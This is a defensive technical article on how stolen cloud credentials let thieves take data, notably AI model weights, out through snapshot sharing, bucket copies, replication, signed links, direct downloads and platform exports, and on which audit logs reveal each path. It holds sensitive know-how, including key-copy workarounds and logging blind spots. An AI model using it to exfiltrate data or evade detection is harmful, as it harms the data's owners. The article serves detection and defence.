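# Data theft through cloud services that network egress monitoring does not see, and how to detect it for AI model weights

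## Cloud storage, credentials and what egress monitoring can see

Data exfiltration is the movement of stolen data to a place the thief controls. Companies have traditionally looked for it through egress monitoring, which means watching or limiting the traffic that leaves their own networks. But much company data now sits outside those networks, in cloud accounts. A cloud account (or cloud tenancy) is the part of a provider's service that one customer controls, with its own users, storage and permissions. A thief who obtains the right password or access key can often take data out of such an account without sending any of it through the customer's network. Whether the victim notices then depends on other records, mostly ones the provider keeps.

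The problem is especially serious for AI developers because anyone who has a model's weights can run the model. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. They make up most of a trained model, and developers store them as very large files. How a theft of these files could evade monitoring at the network gateway, and what might reveal it, depends on how cloud storage works.

### Storage, keys and credentials

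Most files in a cloud account are kept in an object store, which holds files in named containers called buckets. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its object store the Simple Storage Service (S3), and Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offer close equivalents. The provider runs the object store as a separate service with its own internet address, not as a disk inside one of the customer's machines. A program reads a file by sending that address a web request that names the bucket and the file.

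Customers also rent virtual machines, which work from virtual disks. A snapshot is a stored copy of such a disk, or of a database, at one moment. Administrators take snapshots as backups and can later build a new disk from one, either in the same account or in another account that the owner has given permission. Like a file in a bucket, a snapshot is kept in the provider's storage and has no connection to the customer's network. It contains whatever the disk contained, so a snapshot of a machine that was serving an AI model may well include the weights.

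Providers encrypt stored data, and many customers keep the controlling key in the provider's key service, which never releases it. The storage service usually encrypts the data with a separate data key, which it stores only in encrypted form. When someone requests the data, the storage service sends the encrypted data key to the key service, which decrypts it only if the requester has permission to use the controlling key. The storage service then decrypts the data and sends it to the requester. This encryption protects the data from someone who steals a physical disk, or who has permission to read the storage but not to use the controlling key. It does not stop a thief whose stolen identity has both permissions, because the provider decrypts the data for the thief as it would for an employee.

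A credential establishes that identity. It can be a password, an access key or a temporary token, and it lets its holder act as a particular user or program. The provider checks that the credential is valid, then checks the permissions attached to the identity and to the data. By default, it does not check where the request came from, so a laptop on a hotel network can use a valid key to get the same file as a server inside the company.

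Customers can change that default. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration*, a June 2026 post on the company's security blog, recommends a "data perimeter", a set of account-wide rules that let only trusted identities reach trusted resources, and only from expected networks. The rules grant no new access. They add a second check to the ordinary permissions, so a valid key that would otherwise be enough on its own can fail when used from an unknown network.

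### Where egress monitoring sits

A cloud customer's machines usually sit in a virtual network that the customer defines, called a virtual private cloud (VPC) in AWS. Each machine joins it through a network interface, the virtual counterpart of a network card. The AWS post describes a common design for monitoring outbound traffic, in which many VPCs send their traffic to a central hub. The hub routes everything bound for the internet through a firewall and then a NAT gateway. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Network Firewall Proxy in Preview to Simplify Managed Egress Security* (2025) explains that a NAT gateway translates the internal addresses of outgoing traffic. Without the firewall, the traffic goes straight to the NAT gateway and out to the internet.

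The firewall, which does most of the inspecting, can block traffic by destination address, port, protocol or country, and AWS's *Centralized egress* describes rules that limit internet access to named domains. According to the AWS post, the firewall can also search packet contents for known attack patterns and decrypt web traffic to read it. An approved list of domains is the strictest of these controls because a hijacked server that tries to send files to an unlisted address fails to connect.

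Flow logs record which addresses exchanged traffic and how much, but they don't block traffic or capture its content. A customer can create one for a virtual network, a subnet or a single network interface. AWS's *Flow logs basics* specifies that a log for a network or subnet covers every interface in it. According to AWS's *Flow log records*, each entry describes one flow on one interface during a set time window. It lists the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, the protocol and the number of bytes. An analyst can add up the bytes and find, for instance, that one server sent 400 GB overnight to an address that had never received anything before.

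Flow logs are incomplete even for traffic inside the customer's own network. AWS's *Flow log limitations* lists several kinds of traffic that the logs never capture, and warns that AWS may skip some records when capacity runs short or an internal error occurs. One omission that matters for theft is traffic to the instance metadata address, from which a virtual machine fetches its temporary credentials. The flow log therefore does not show when an intruder on the machine collects those credentials.

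The other is traffic to Amazon's own DNS server, which turns domain names into numerical addresses. These queries also avoid the firewall, and the AWS post warns that an intruder can hide data in them, giving model weights as an example. Stealing a whole model this way is implausible, because a domain name can hold at most 255 bytes and a terabyte would need about four billion queries. DNS is a realistic way to send out an access key, which is short and may be all a thief needs.

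The larger limit is that firewalls and flow logs cover only traffic that passes through the customer's own network. AWS's *Logging IP traffic using VPC Flow Logs* defines the feature as a record of traffic to and from the network interfaces in the customer's virtual network. Storage buckets and snapshots have no interface there. If an outsider with a valid credential downloads a file directly from the storage service, no packet crosses an interface that the customer owns. The firewall and the flow log therefore have no traffic to inspect or record, however well the customer has configured them.

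### Two senses of "bypass"

Writers on cloud security often say that a theft "bypassed" egress monitoring, and they use the word for two different events.

In the first case, the thief moves the data into their own account with the same provider, so the transfer never leaves the provider's network. They might share a snapshot or have the provider copy files from one bucket to another. *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019), an entry in the public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, notes that a defender who watches for large transfers out of the cloud environment may not be watching for transfers to another account within it. Such a transfer can use the provider's ordinary interfaces and internal addresses, and so avoid any external connection. The thief can later download the data from their own account, and the victim has no record of that download.

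A machine inside the customer's network can also take part in this kind of theft. The AWS post recommends private endpoints, which carry traffic between a virtual network and services such as S3 without sending it over the internet. This is sound practice, but it also takes storage traffic off the route that the firewall inspects. A flow log would still show that the machine had sent a large amount of data to the storage service, but not whose bucket received it, because all customers of the service share the same range of addresses. AWS therefore recommends a rule on the endpoint itself that refuses any bucket outside the customer's organisation. The rule applies only to requests that pass through that endpoint, so it does not stop a thief working from elsewhere.

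In the second sense, the data does reach the internet, but it leaves from the provider's address rather than the customer's gateway. This happens when someone with a stolen key downloads files directly from the object store. It also happens when a thief queries data held on a third-party platform such as Snowflake, which stores its customers' data and returns query results from its own servers. Links that grant access to anyone who holds them work the same way, and MITRE puts them in the same catalogue entry as transfers between accounts.

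A direct download and a shared snapshot leave different clues. In a direct download, the provider knows the outside network address because it sent the data there. AWS's threat-detection service, GuardDuty, uses that address. According to the AWS post, it raises an alert when a request to read or copy S3 files comes from an address on a list of known malicious ones, though this type of alert can cover only addresses that somebody has already listed. When a thief shares a snapshot with another account, there may be no suspicious address. The main clue is the number of the account that received permission, and a defender has to know which account numbers belong to the company to recognize one that doesn't.

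MITRE advises defenders to monitor events inside the account, such as someone sharing a snapshot, exporting a backup or changing the rules on a bucket, rather than traffic volumes. Its catalogue entry also covers thefts that are not a "bypass" in either sense. Two of the three groups it gives as examples, INC Ransom and RedCurl, sent stolen files to Mega, a commercial file-storage service. If an upload like that starts on a company machine, it crosses the company's gateway, and egress monitoring has a fair chance of catching it.

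### How large a model's weights are

Whether a gateway would catch stolen weights depends first on their size. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* describes weights as the numerical values that a model learned in training. Each value is a parameter, so the file size is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one.

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, makes a convenient example because its weights are public. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, dates their release to October 29, 2026. Nobody needs to steal this model, but developers of closed models seldom publish a parameter count and Mistral does. Mistral (2026) puts the total at 1.05 trillion. At one byte per parameter the sum is:

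1.05 × 10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 1.05 × 10¹² bytes, or about 1.05 TB.

One byte per parameter is a realistic figure, since the released version uses an eight-bit format. *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (CodeReport Global, 2026) gives sizes for other formats of about 2.1 TB at two bytes per parameter and 525 GB at half a byte. Mistral's much smaller figure of 52 billion "active" parameters does not reduce the file size. The model uses only a few of its many specialised sub-networks at each step, but different steps use different ones, so a thief would need them all.

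Real files can be somewhat larger than the simple estimate. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, reports about 610 GB for the four-bit version, some 16 per cent above that estimate. Compressed formats must also store scaling factors and often leave parts of the model uncompressed, which probably accounts for most of the gap. Lautier also lists versions that outside developers have compressed much further, to between 302 and 378 GB at two bits and 233 GB at one bit, with no public measurement of how much quality they lose. A defender who sets an alarm by volume should therefore start from the smallest version worth stealing, which may be a quarter of the size of the original.

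Weights seldom come as a single file. aikitoria's *Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411_sm89_tp8_fp8*, on Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish models, splits an older Mistral model into numbered parts of 15.4 GB each. At that size, Mistral Large 4 would fill about 68 files.

### Why volume betrays a download but not a permission

A terabyte is hard to hide at most gateways. Sending 1.05 TB over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about two hours and twenty minutes, even if nothing else uses the line. The flow log would show a very large number of bytes going from one machine to one or a few destinations. Stolen passwords or customer records, by contrast, may fit in a few megabytes and go unnoticed among ordinary web traffic.

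How much a terabyte stands out depends on the network's normal outgoing traffic. *Challenges implementing egress controls in a large AWS environment* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, describes a system that handled "many Terabytes" of outgoing traffic every day. Another terabyte there might raise the daily total by a tenth or less, so a threshold on the total would be a poor way to detect theft. A threshold for each destination would work better, since few outside addresses have a legitimate reason to receive a terabyte from a machine that holds weights.

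Counting outbound bytes does not reveal a theft in which the thief changes a permission and leaves the data where it is. To share a snapshot with another account, a user sends the provider a request containing little more than the snapshot's identifier and the other account's number. The request is a few kilobytes at most, whether the snapshot holds 1 GB or a terabyte of weights. If it comes from inside the watched network, the flow log records only a brief encrypted exchange with the provider, like those that administrators' tools produce all day. A request from the thief's own computer does not appear in the log at all. Any copying happens later between the provider's own storage systems, so it does not add to the byte count at the customer's gateway.

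## Four ways data leaves a cloud account without passing the watched gateway

A thief has four main ways to take data out of a cloud account without going through the customer's gateway. They can share a snapshot with an outside account, have the storage service copy files to an outside bucket, download files directly with a stolen credential, or have a connected third-party platform export the data. All four use features that companies need for ordinary work.

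MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue lists transfers to an attacker's account on the same cloud service as technique T1537, and collection of files directly from cloud storage as T1530. The details of how each path works come mostly from the providers' manuals. These are good evidence that a path exists, because they describe what the service will do for anyone with the right permissions, but they don't show how often thieves use it. ATT&CK is little help with frequency either. Of the three groups it gives as examples of T1537, only Storm-0501 used a cloud provider's own copying tool, and nobody can calculate a rate from such examples because they depend on what victims and investigators have published.

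The details below are for AWS. Azure and Google Cloud have similar features, but their permissions and default settings differ.

### Sharing a snapshot or machine image

Companies share snapshots between accounts to move applications, keep backups or meet audit rules. AWS's *Copy an Amazon EBS snapshot* notes that a copy in a second account protects a company if someone compromises its main one. (EBS, or Elastic Block Store, is AWS's virtual disk service.) Companies also share machine images, which are templates for starting new virtual machines and include snapshots of the machine's disks. A post on AWS's security blog explains that sharing one encrypted image saves a company from storing a copy in every account.

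To share a snapshot, a thief needs permission to change its access settings, and also permission to create one if they find no suitable snapshot. The thief then enters the outside account's ID or makes the snapshot public to every AWS customer. AWS warns that sharing a snapshot gives the recipient all of its data.

The data moves only when the recipient copies the snapshot or builds a disk from it. Both happen inside AWS, so the data crosses only the boundary between the two customers' accounts. In *Stealing an EBS snapshot by creating a snapshot and sharing it*, Datadog Security Labs expects a thief to copy the snapshot into an environment they control.

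Unlike the sharing request, the copy takes longer for a larger snapshot. AWS's *Time-based copies for Amazon EBS snapshots and EBS-backed AMIs* gives a rough idea of the speed. It describes a paid option in which the customer chooses how long a copy should take, in steps of 15 minutes, and a single copy can run at up to 500 MiB per second. For a snapshot that holds only the 1.05 TB of Mistral Large 4:

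1.05 × 10¹² bytes ÷ (500 × 1,048,576 bytes per second) ≈ 2,003 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

A customer could therefore choose a time as short as 45 minutes, for about $18 extra. AWS does not promise a particular speed for a standard copy.

Encryption makes sharing a snapshot harder, and how much harder depends on the key. AWS won't share a snapshot encrypted with the default key that it manages for the customer. It will share one encrypted with a "customer managed" key, which the customer creates in AWS's key service and sets the rules for, but the owner must also let the outside account use the key. AWS's *Share the KMS key used to encrypt a shared Amazon EBS snapshot* lists six permissions the recipient needs, including permission to decrypt. A thief who can change the snapshot's settings but not the key's rules therefore can't get readable data by sharing. A thief with an administrator's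 stolen identity may well be able to change both.

Copying a snapshot or image under a different key also gets around the ban on sharing under the default key. AWS provides customers with an automated procedure that creates a customer managed key, makes a copy under it and shares the copy, and it gives similar instructions for database snapshots. A thief whose stolen identity can create keys and copy snapshots could do the same. The default key still helps the defender, because the thief needs more permissions and has to wait for a full copy inside the victim's account before sharing anything.

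The victim may have a short time to undo the sharing. A disk built from a shared, encrypted snapshot still depends on the original owner's key, so AWS advises recipients to make their own copy under their own key in case the owner withdraws access. If the victim withdraws the key permission before a thief finishes making such a copy, the thief may lose the data. Once the copy is finished, it no longer depends on anything the victim controls.

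### Copying, replication and signed links between buckets

The storage service can copy a file between buckets without sending it to the requester. Companies use this to move data between accounts, as AWS's *Copy data from an Amazon S3 bucket to another account and Region* describes. For large jobs, a customer can give AWS's batch service a list of files to copy to another account.

According to AWS's *CopyObject*, the requester needs permission to read the original and to write to the destination bucket. A thief who has stolen an identity that can already read the files can set their own bucket to accept files from it. This works without any change to the victim's settings, provided that no other rule stops the identity from writing to outside buckets. A thief with permission to edit the rules on the victim's bucket can instead give their own account read access. A defender who watches only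 for changes to bucket rules would miss the copy made with the stolen identity.

The requester's connection carries the instruction and a short reply, while the file moves inside the provider's storage system. Larger files still take longer to copy, and S3 may cancel a copy if the requester disconnects before it finishes. A single copy request handles up to 5 GB, so a larger file, such as each 15.4 GB piece of the older Mistral model, has to be copied in parts with several requests. If the two buckets are in different AWS regions, AWS charges the transfer to the account that owns the original, so the theft may appear on the victim's bill.

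Encryption under a customer managed key stops some of these copies but not all. AWS's *Why do cross-account users receive Access Denied errors* explains that an outside account needs permission to use both the bucket and the key, so opening the bucket is not enough. An outside account can't read files encrypted under AWS's default key, according to AWS's guide to S3 encryption. But if the thief uses an identity from the victim's account that can read the bucket and use the key, S3 decrypts the original and writes a new copy to the thief's bucket, and that copy need not be encrypted under the victim's key.

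Replication automates the copying. Once the owner sets a rule on a bucket, S3 copies new files to another bucket as they arrive. Companies use it for backups or to keep data closer to their users. AWS's *Setting up permissions for live replication* explains that the owner gives S3 a role with permission to read the source and write to the destination. If another account owns the destination, its owner must agree to receive the files, and a thief who owns that account can do so. A separate batch job can copy files that were already in the bucket. AWS adds that if files are encrypted through the key service, the key's owner must also grant permission to use the key across accounts.

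A thief therefore needs permission to change the bucket's replication settings and to give S3 a suitable role. Once the replication rule is in place, S3 copies the data under that role, and the thief doesn't have to stay connected. Revoking the stolen credential would probably not stop the copying, because S3 isn't using it. The victim would also have to remove the rule or the role's permissions. If a developer saved each new version of a model to the same bucket, the rule could keep sending new weights to the thief.

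Signed links, which AWS calls presigned URLs, let anyone who has the link download a particular file for a limited time. Azure's equivalent is the shared access signature. A company might give a presigned URL to a customer who has no AWS account. AWS's *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs* (2025) notes that the customer can then download the file directly from S3, so the company's servers don't have to relay it.

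The guide says signed links "create no new access to data". A link works only while the identity that signed it has permission to read the file, but the holder doesn't need a credential of their own. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* gives a maximum life of seven days, or less if the signer used a temporary credential. Links signed by a virtual machine's identity typically last about six hours. S3 checks the expiry time when a download starts, so a large file can finish downloading after its link has expired.

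S3 sends the file when someone uses the link, not when the link is created. The file goes to that person's machine, which may be a rented server at the same provider or a laptop on the internet, and it crosses the victim's gateway only if that machine is inside the victim's network. Encrypting the file doesn't prevent the download if whoever signed the link has permission to decrypt it.

### Direct download with a stolen credential

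Programs normally read files from an object store by downloading them, so a server loading a model at startup makes much the same request as a thief with a stolen key. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data from Cloud Storage* (T1530, 2019) notes that attackers find credentials in places like source code repositories and logs. It also describes buckets mistakenly left public, from which a thief can download files without any credential.

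Downloading a file from a private bucket requires permission to read it and, if it is encrypted with a key from the key service, permission to use that key. According to AWS, the user doesn't have to specify the key. A server that runs the model normally needs both permissions, so the encryption offers little protection if someone steals that server's credential.

S3 sends the data directly to the thief's machine. The data crosses the internet if that machine is outside AWS, but may stay on AWS's network if the thief rented the machine from AWS. The customer's gateway might see the transfer if the thief works from one of the company's own machines, for instance by downloading files to a company server and then uploading them elsewhere.

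With this method, unlike snapshot sharing, the thief has no usable weights until a large transfer finishes. Transferring the 1.05 TB model takes about two hours and 20 minutes at one gigabit per second, or 14 minutes at ten. A thief can also fetch the files separately over several days.

A customer managed key is still in the provider's key service, so calling it a "customer-held key" can suggest more protection than it gives. Some customers keep the key in an external key store, outside AWS, and AWS makes them responsible for keeping it available. They can cut off decryption by disconnecting the key. While the key is connected, however, it has to work for the customer's own programs, and a thief using one of those programs' identities may also be able to decrypt the data.

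A company protects its files better if it encrypts them before uploading and never gives the provider the key. A thief who copies or downloads the files then gets only encrypted data and must steal the key separately. But any machine that runs the model needs the decrypted weights, so an intruder there may find them in memory or on disk. A snapshot of that disk could also contain them.

### Export through a data platform or integration

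A data platform such as Snowflake can write query results to a storage location outside the platform. Analysts use this to pass results to other software. Companies also connect online services with integration tokens, which are credentials that let one service read or change a customer's data in another. For example, a sales tool might use a token to read customer records every hour.

ATT&CK gives much less technical detail about this path than AWS's manuals do about the other three. T1530 notes that attackers may collect data through an online application's programming interface rather than through the screens people use. It recommends looking for patterns such as a user approving an outside application, which then downloads large numbers of files. MITRE ATT&CK's *Cross-Platform Detection of Data Transfer to Cloud Account* (2025) adds that attackers can use the built-in sharing features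 of online services to give outsiders access to data or transfer ownership of it.

The platform has its own accounts and permissions, separate from those of the customer's cloud account. A thief needs an identity or token that can read the data. To export the data to storage they control, they also need permission to use that storage or add it as a destination. The platform's servers then send the data there, so none of it has to pass through the customer's network. A thief can shorten the export by writing a query that selects only the most valuable records.

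Encryption gives little protection here because a platform has to decrypt data to run queries on it. Some platforms let customers control the encryption key so they can shut off the platform's access in an emergency.

Model weights are unlikely to be stolen through a database export, since they are stored as large files rather than tables. A connected service is a more plausible risk. If an outside backup or model-testing service has a token that can read the bucket holding the weights, a thief who steals the token can read the weights too.

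### Testing ATT&CK's mitigations

T1537 lists four mitigations: network filtering, data loss prevention, restrictions on sharing, and limits on user permissions. For network filtering, MITRE recommends blocking transfers to "untrusted VPCs", meaning virtual networks the company doesn't trust. That would help if an intruder linked the victim's virtual network to their own and copied files between machines. But buckets and snapshots aren't inside a virtual network, so the filter has no effect on a shared snapshot or a copy from one bucket to another.

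MITRE ATT&CK's *Filter Network Traffic* (2019), the general entry for this mitigation, gives proxy servers and dividing a network into segments as examples. T1530 uses the same heading to recommend a different control, in which customers have the cloud provider accept requests only from expected addresses. The provider checks each request when it arrives, so the control can work even when the traffic never reaches the customer's network. The table compares this control with a firewall at the customer's gateway.

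| Path | Firewall at the customer's gateway | Provider's check on where a request came from |
|---|---|---|
| Shared snapshot or image | Can see only the brief sharing request, and only if it comes from inside the network | Can refuse the sharing request, but a check on the victim's users doesn't cover the recipient's later copy |
| Server-side copy | Can see only the copy requests, and only if they come from inside the network | Can refuse copy requests from unexpected networks |
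| Replication | Can see only the request that creates the rule, and only if it comes from inside the network | Can refuse that request, but a check on the victim's users doesn't cover S3's later copying |
| Signed link | Can see the download only if someone uses the link inside the network | Can refuse downloads from unexpected networks |
| Direct download | Can see the download only if the thief uses a machine inside the network | Can refuse downloads from unexpected networks |
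| Platform export | Can see a request made from inside the network, but not the platform's transfer to outside storage | Depends on the platform, and may not catch a stolen token used from an approved service's address |

Checking the source network is therefore most useful against direct downloads, signed links and server-side copies. It doesn't stop a thief who has taken over a machine on an approved network. To block copies from such a machine to outside buckets, the company can use the private endpoint rule described earlier.

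Customers must also decide how to treat requests that AWS's own services make for them. AWS's example of a network rule for users exempts these requests because they don't come from the customer's addresses. Applying the rule to the bucket instead covers every request for its files, but might block legitimate replication. AWS also says that a user's network restrictions don't cover the link that its Lambda service itself signs when the user requests the code of a program on Lambda. That link gives access only to the program's code.

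Google's VPC Service Controls restricts requests to Google's cloud services across a boundary that the customer defines. Despite its name, it is closer to the provider's check in the table than to a filter between virtual networks. *T1537 Transfer Data to Cloud Account Mappings*, from the MITRE-linked Center for Threat-Informed Defense, maps this control to T1537. AWS customers can build something similar with the data perimeter rules introduced earlier.

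Data loss prevention software scans for sensitive content and blocks users from sharing it outside the organisation. It suits documents in an office suite, where it can read each file and identify the recipients. It is less suited to model weights, which contain no words or card numbers to recognise, although a company could label the files or block them by name. It also wouldn't normally scan a disk snapshot when someone changes the snapshot's permissions.

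MITRE's examples of sharing restrictions come from Microsoft SharePoint and Google Drive, where an administrator can turn off external sharing or limit it to certain domains. The closest built-in setting for AWS snapshots blocks only public sharing, so a user can still share a snapshot privately with a named outside account. A thief has little reason to make a snapshot public, since every other AWS customer could then use it. To stop private sharing, the company has to remove the permission to share snapshots or add an account-wide rule against it.

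Limiting user permissions helps against all four paths because each requires some kind of access. It works best against snapshot sharing and replication, since a program that only runs a model doesn't need to do either. A company can also separate permission to manage encryption keys from permission to manage storage, so one stolen identity can't change both. AWS's rules on sharing keys make this separation useful in practice. T1537 doesn't list encryption as a mitigation, although T1530 does.

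Permissions are a weaker defence against direct download. A server that loads a model must be able to read and decrypt the weights, and those permissions are enough for a thief with its credential to download them. The company can limit which machines have that access and how long their credentials last, but it can't remove the access without stopping the model from running.

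## What the providers' audit logs record and what they leave out

An audit log is a provider's record of requests made by people and programs in a customer's account. Because the provider writes the log, it can cover requests from a thief's own computer as well as those from inside the company. According to AWS, each entry in its audit log, CloudTrail, gives the identity that made the request, the operation, the time and the internet address the request came from.

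Whether a theft appears in the log depends largely on the kind of request the thief makes. A control-plane event, which AWS calls a management event, is a request that deals with settings or permissions, such as sharing a snapshot. A data-plane event is a request to read or write the stored data. The large cloud providers record most control-plane events automatically, but a customer usually has to turn on logging for reads of stored files and pay for it. The logs of an account with default settings will therefore show a thief sharing a snapshot, but probably not a thief downloading the same data from a bucket.

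### Control-plane logs

AWS CloudTrail records management events from the day a customer opens an account. It keeps the past 90 days in a free, searchable "event history" that nobody can alter. The history covers one AWS region at a time, so an investigator has to search every region where a thief might have worked.

The event history keeps entries for only 90 days, so a company that learns in October that someone has its weights won't find the entry for a snapshot the thief shared in May. To keep entries longer, the customer has to set up a "trail", which delivers log files to a bucket, where the customer decides how long to keep them. AWS delivers one copy of the management events for free, apart from storage, and charges $2 per 100,000 events for each further copy. AWS also has a paid query service, CloudTrail Lake, that can hold events for up to ten years.

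AWS gives two figures for how long log entries take to arrive. *Logging options for Amazon S3* lists delivery every 15 minutes for management events and every five minutes for data events. *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average of about five minutes after the request, with no guarantee. Even a 15-minute delay could leave time to act, because the fastest paid copy of a 1.05 TB snapshot takes about 33 minutes, as calculated earlier. If a thief shared an encrypted snapshot of that size and began copying it immediately, and the log entry arrived 15 minutes later, the company would have about 18 minutes to withdraw permission to use the key. It would need an automatic alert to do so, because the copy would be finished before anyone read the log the next morning.

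Google Cloud and Azure have similar logs, both free. Google's Admin Activity log is always on and goes back 400 days. Azure's activity log is on by default but goes back only 90 days. If a theft were discovered six months later, only Google of the three providers would still have the default log from that time.

An intruder with administrator rights may try to stop or alter the logs. CloudTrail records changes to a trail's settings as management events, and it can sign its log files so that customers can check whether they were changed after delivery. Security researchers have found requests that CloudTrail did not record as expected, so a missing entry does not prove that no request was made.

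### The record of a shared snapshot

When a user changes who may use a disk snapshot, CloudTrail records an event named ModifySnapshotAttribute. Datadog Security Labs publish an example of the part that describes the change, and Elastic's *AWS EC2 EBS Snapshot Shared or Made Public* (2024), a guide from a security software company, explains which parts of the whole entry an investigator should read. The main fields are these:

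| Field | Content | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| User identity | The user or role, and the access key | Shows whose credential the thief used, and allows a search for its other requests |
| Source address | The internet address of the request | Can be compared with the company's usual addresses |
| User agent | The program that sent the request | May differ from the tools that administrators normally use |
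| `snapshotId` | The snapshot's identifier | Leads to the disk, and so to the machine it came from |
| `attributeType` | `CREATE_VOLUME_PERMISSION` | Confirms that the change concerns who may build a disk from the snapshot |
| `createVolumePermission`, under `add` | The recipient's `userId` | Identifies the account that can now use the data |

Despite its name, the `userId` field holds a 12-digit AWS account number. If someone makes the snapshot public, the entry has the group `all` instead of an account number. Datadog adds that if the customer has blocked public sharing, the attempt fails with an error that is also worth watching for.

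This entry is the best evidence that any of the four paths leaves by default. It identifies the receiving account but doesn't include the account owner's name, the size of the snapshot or the contents of the disk. The company has to find the size and contents from its own records.

Much legitimate snapshot sharing looks the same as theft in the logs. Elastic advises investigators to check whether the recipient is an approved account in the same organisation, whether a backup tool made the change, and whether the time matches planned maintenance. It also suggests searching for other requests from the same user or address, such as CreateSnapshot or ExportImage, which writes a machine image to a bucket. A CreateSnapshot entry just before the sharing strengthens suspicion, but a thief who finds a suitable old snapshot doesn't need to create one.

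### What the owner can learn about the recipient

The snapshot's owner can't search the recipient's CloudTrail log, but AWS sends the owner a few entries about what other accounts do with a shared snapshot. According to AWS, SharedSnapshotCopyInitiated means that someone has started to copy the snapshot, and SharedSnapshotVolumeCreated means that someone is building a disk from it. AWS describes a general category for such entries, which are events that a service generates because another account made a call with a resource the customer owns.

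These two events let a company distinguish a mistaken permission, which it can still withdraw, from a probable loss of data. However, they do not cover every way to read a snapshot. Backup software can also use a set of AWS operations called the EBS direct APIs to read a snapshot in small blocks without first building a disk. AWS classifies these reads as data events, which it does not log by default. Turning on logging doesn't help the owner of a shared snapshot much, because AWS does not send the owner data events for another account's actions on the snapshot. A company that finds an unknown account on a snapshot's permission list should therefore assume that the recipient may have read the data, even if there is no copy event.

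The same logs are more useful when the thief reads blocks with an identity from the victim's own account. The example entries from AWS show a block size of 524,288 bytes. At that size, reading 1.05 TB takes about two million requests:

1.05 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 524,288 bytes per block ≈ 2.0 million blocks.

If the customer has turned on data events for snapshots, two million reads by an identity that doesn't run backups should be easy to find.

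After the recipient makes an independent copy, all further log entries go to the recipient's account. Elastic advises victims to contact AWS Support if they suspect copying to an outside account.

Buckets are different because the data stays in the owner's bucket while an outsider reads it. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* explains that when one account requests a file from another account's bucket, CloudTrail delivers the log entry to both the requester and the bucket's owner, even if the owner doesn't have permission to read the file. However, if an outside account grants someone access to an individual file by email address, the owner's copy of the entry omits the address and the permission. The owner receives these entries only if it has turned on logging for files.

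### Logs of file reads and copies

S3 has two logs for requests to read, write or copy files, and both are off by default. One consists of CloudTrail's data events and the other of "server access logs", which S3 writes itself. AWS compare them, and the differences that matter most for theft are these:

| | CloudTrail data events | S3 server access logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.10 per 100,000 events, plus storage | Free delivery to a bucket, plus storage |
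| Stated delay | Every five minutes | Within a few hours |
| Can cover only chosen files | Yes | No |
| Gives the file's size | No | Yes |
| Includes requests with invalid credentials | No | Yes |
| Lets the customer check for tampering | Yes | No |

Customers can keep either log for as long as they pay to store it, but they can't recover entries for a period when logging was off. CloudTrail's free event history can't fill that gap because it never includes data events. AWS's *WKLD.07* therefore recommends logging data events for any bucket that holds sensitive or business-critical files.

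S3 server access logs are a weak basis for an alert because entries can take hours to arrive, while a thief with a fast connection can download a terabyte in 14 minutes. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* also warns that the logs are not a full account of all requests and that S3 may deliver an entry very late or not at all. Lost entries are rare, according to AWS, so the logs can still help investigators reconstruct a theft afterwards. But if the logs contain downloads of only 67 of a model's 68 files, the thief may still have taken the last one.

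AWS leaves data events off because busy buckets receive very large numbers of requests. AWS give an example of a customer who pays $300 a month to record 300 million of them. Weights, however, are a small number of large files. Even if a server loads Mistral Large 4 in pieces of 8 MB, with a separate request for each piece, the number is modest:

1.05 × 10¹² bytes ÷ (8 × 10⁶ bytes per request) ≈ 131,000 requests, or about 13 cents' worth of logging.

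A developer who loaded the model a thousand times a day would pay about $131 a day for logging, excluding storage. That is little compared with the cost of the servers. Cost is a much stronger argument against logging reads from a bucket of small customer files than from a bucket of weights.

Customers can reduce the bill by choosing which events to record. AWS's *Logging data events* describes filters that select events by file, by operation, or by whether they are reads or writes. A company that records only writes would have a record of changes to its weights but not of downloads. AWS also offers five-minute summaries of activity, at an extra $0.03 per 100,000 events analysed, for customers who want to see trends without searching each entry.

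These entries vary in how well they identify the recipient. When a thief downloads directly with a stolen credential, the entry names the victim's own user or program, so the useful clue is the source address. If the thief instead opens the bucket to an outside account and downloads from there, the entry gives that account as the requester. A server-side copy request contains the name of the destination bucket, but that name may not reveal which account owns it. Before relying on such entries, a company should make a test copy to an outside bucket and check that its filters capture the event.

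Creating a signed link leaves no log entry, because the signer's computer can calculate the signature without contacting S3. A download through the link appears in the object log under the signer's identity. Azure's shared access signatures can work the same way when the signer holds the storage account's key.

The logs also omit some failed requests. If a private endpoint's rule refuses a request, AWS delivers no CloudTrail or server access log entry to the requester or the bucket's owner. A company that follows AWS's advice and blocks copies to outside buckets at the endpoint may stop a theft without finding any sign of it in these two logs. AWS's network activity events, a separate record of requests through private endpoints, can include refused requests. They cost the same as data events and are also off by default.

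Azure and Google also don't log file reads unless the customer turns logging on. In Azure, an administrator has to create a "diagnostic setting" for the storage account and choose where to send the logs. The destination determines how much the logs cost and how long they are kept. Google Cloud's equivalent is the Data Access audit log. According to a guide from the security company Trend Micro, this log is off for storage buckets unless an administrator selects at least one of three types: Admin Read, Data Read and Data Write. A customer investigating stolen files needs Data Read. Google keeps these entries for 30 days by default and charges by volume.

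### Google's single event for reads, downloads and copies

Turning on the log may not be enough if different actions produce the same entry. Mitiga, a company that investigates break-ins to cloud accounts, found that Google Cloud Storage logged the same event when someone read a file, downloaded it, copied it to an outside server or viewed its metadata, such as its creation time. The event is called `storage.objects.get`, according to The CyberWire's *Mitiga on forensic visibility and the Google Cloud Platform* (2023).

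In Mitiga's scenario, a thief controls an identity in the victim's organisation, gives it permission to write to a bucket in the thief's organisation, and copies files there. Normal programs may read the same files thousands or millions of times. The log records the copying and the normal reads as the same type of event, so Mitiga argued that an investigator could hardly tell what the thief had taken, if anything.

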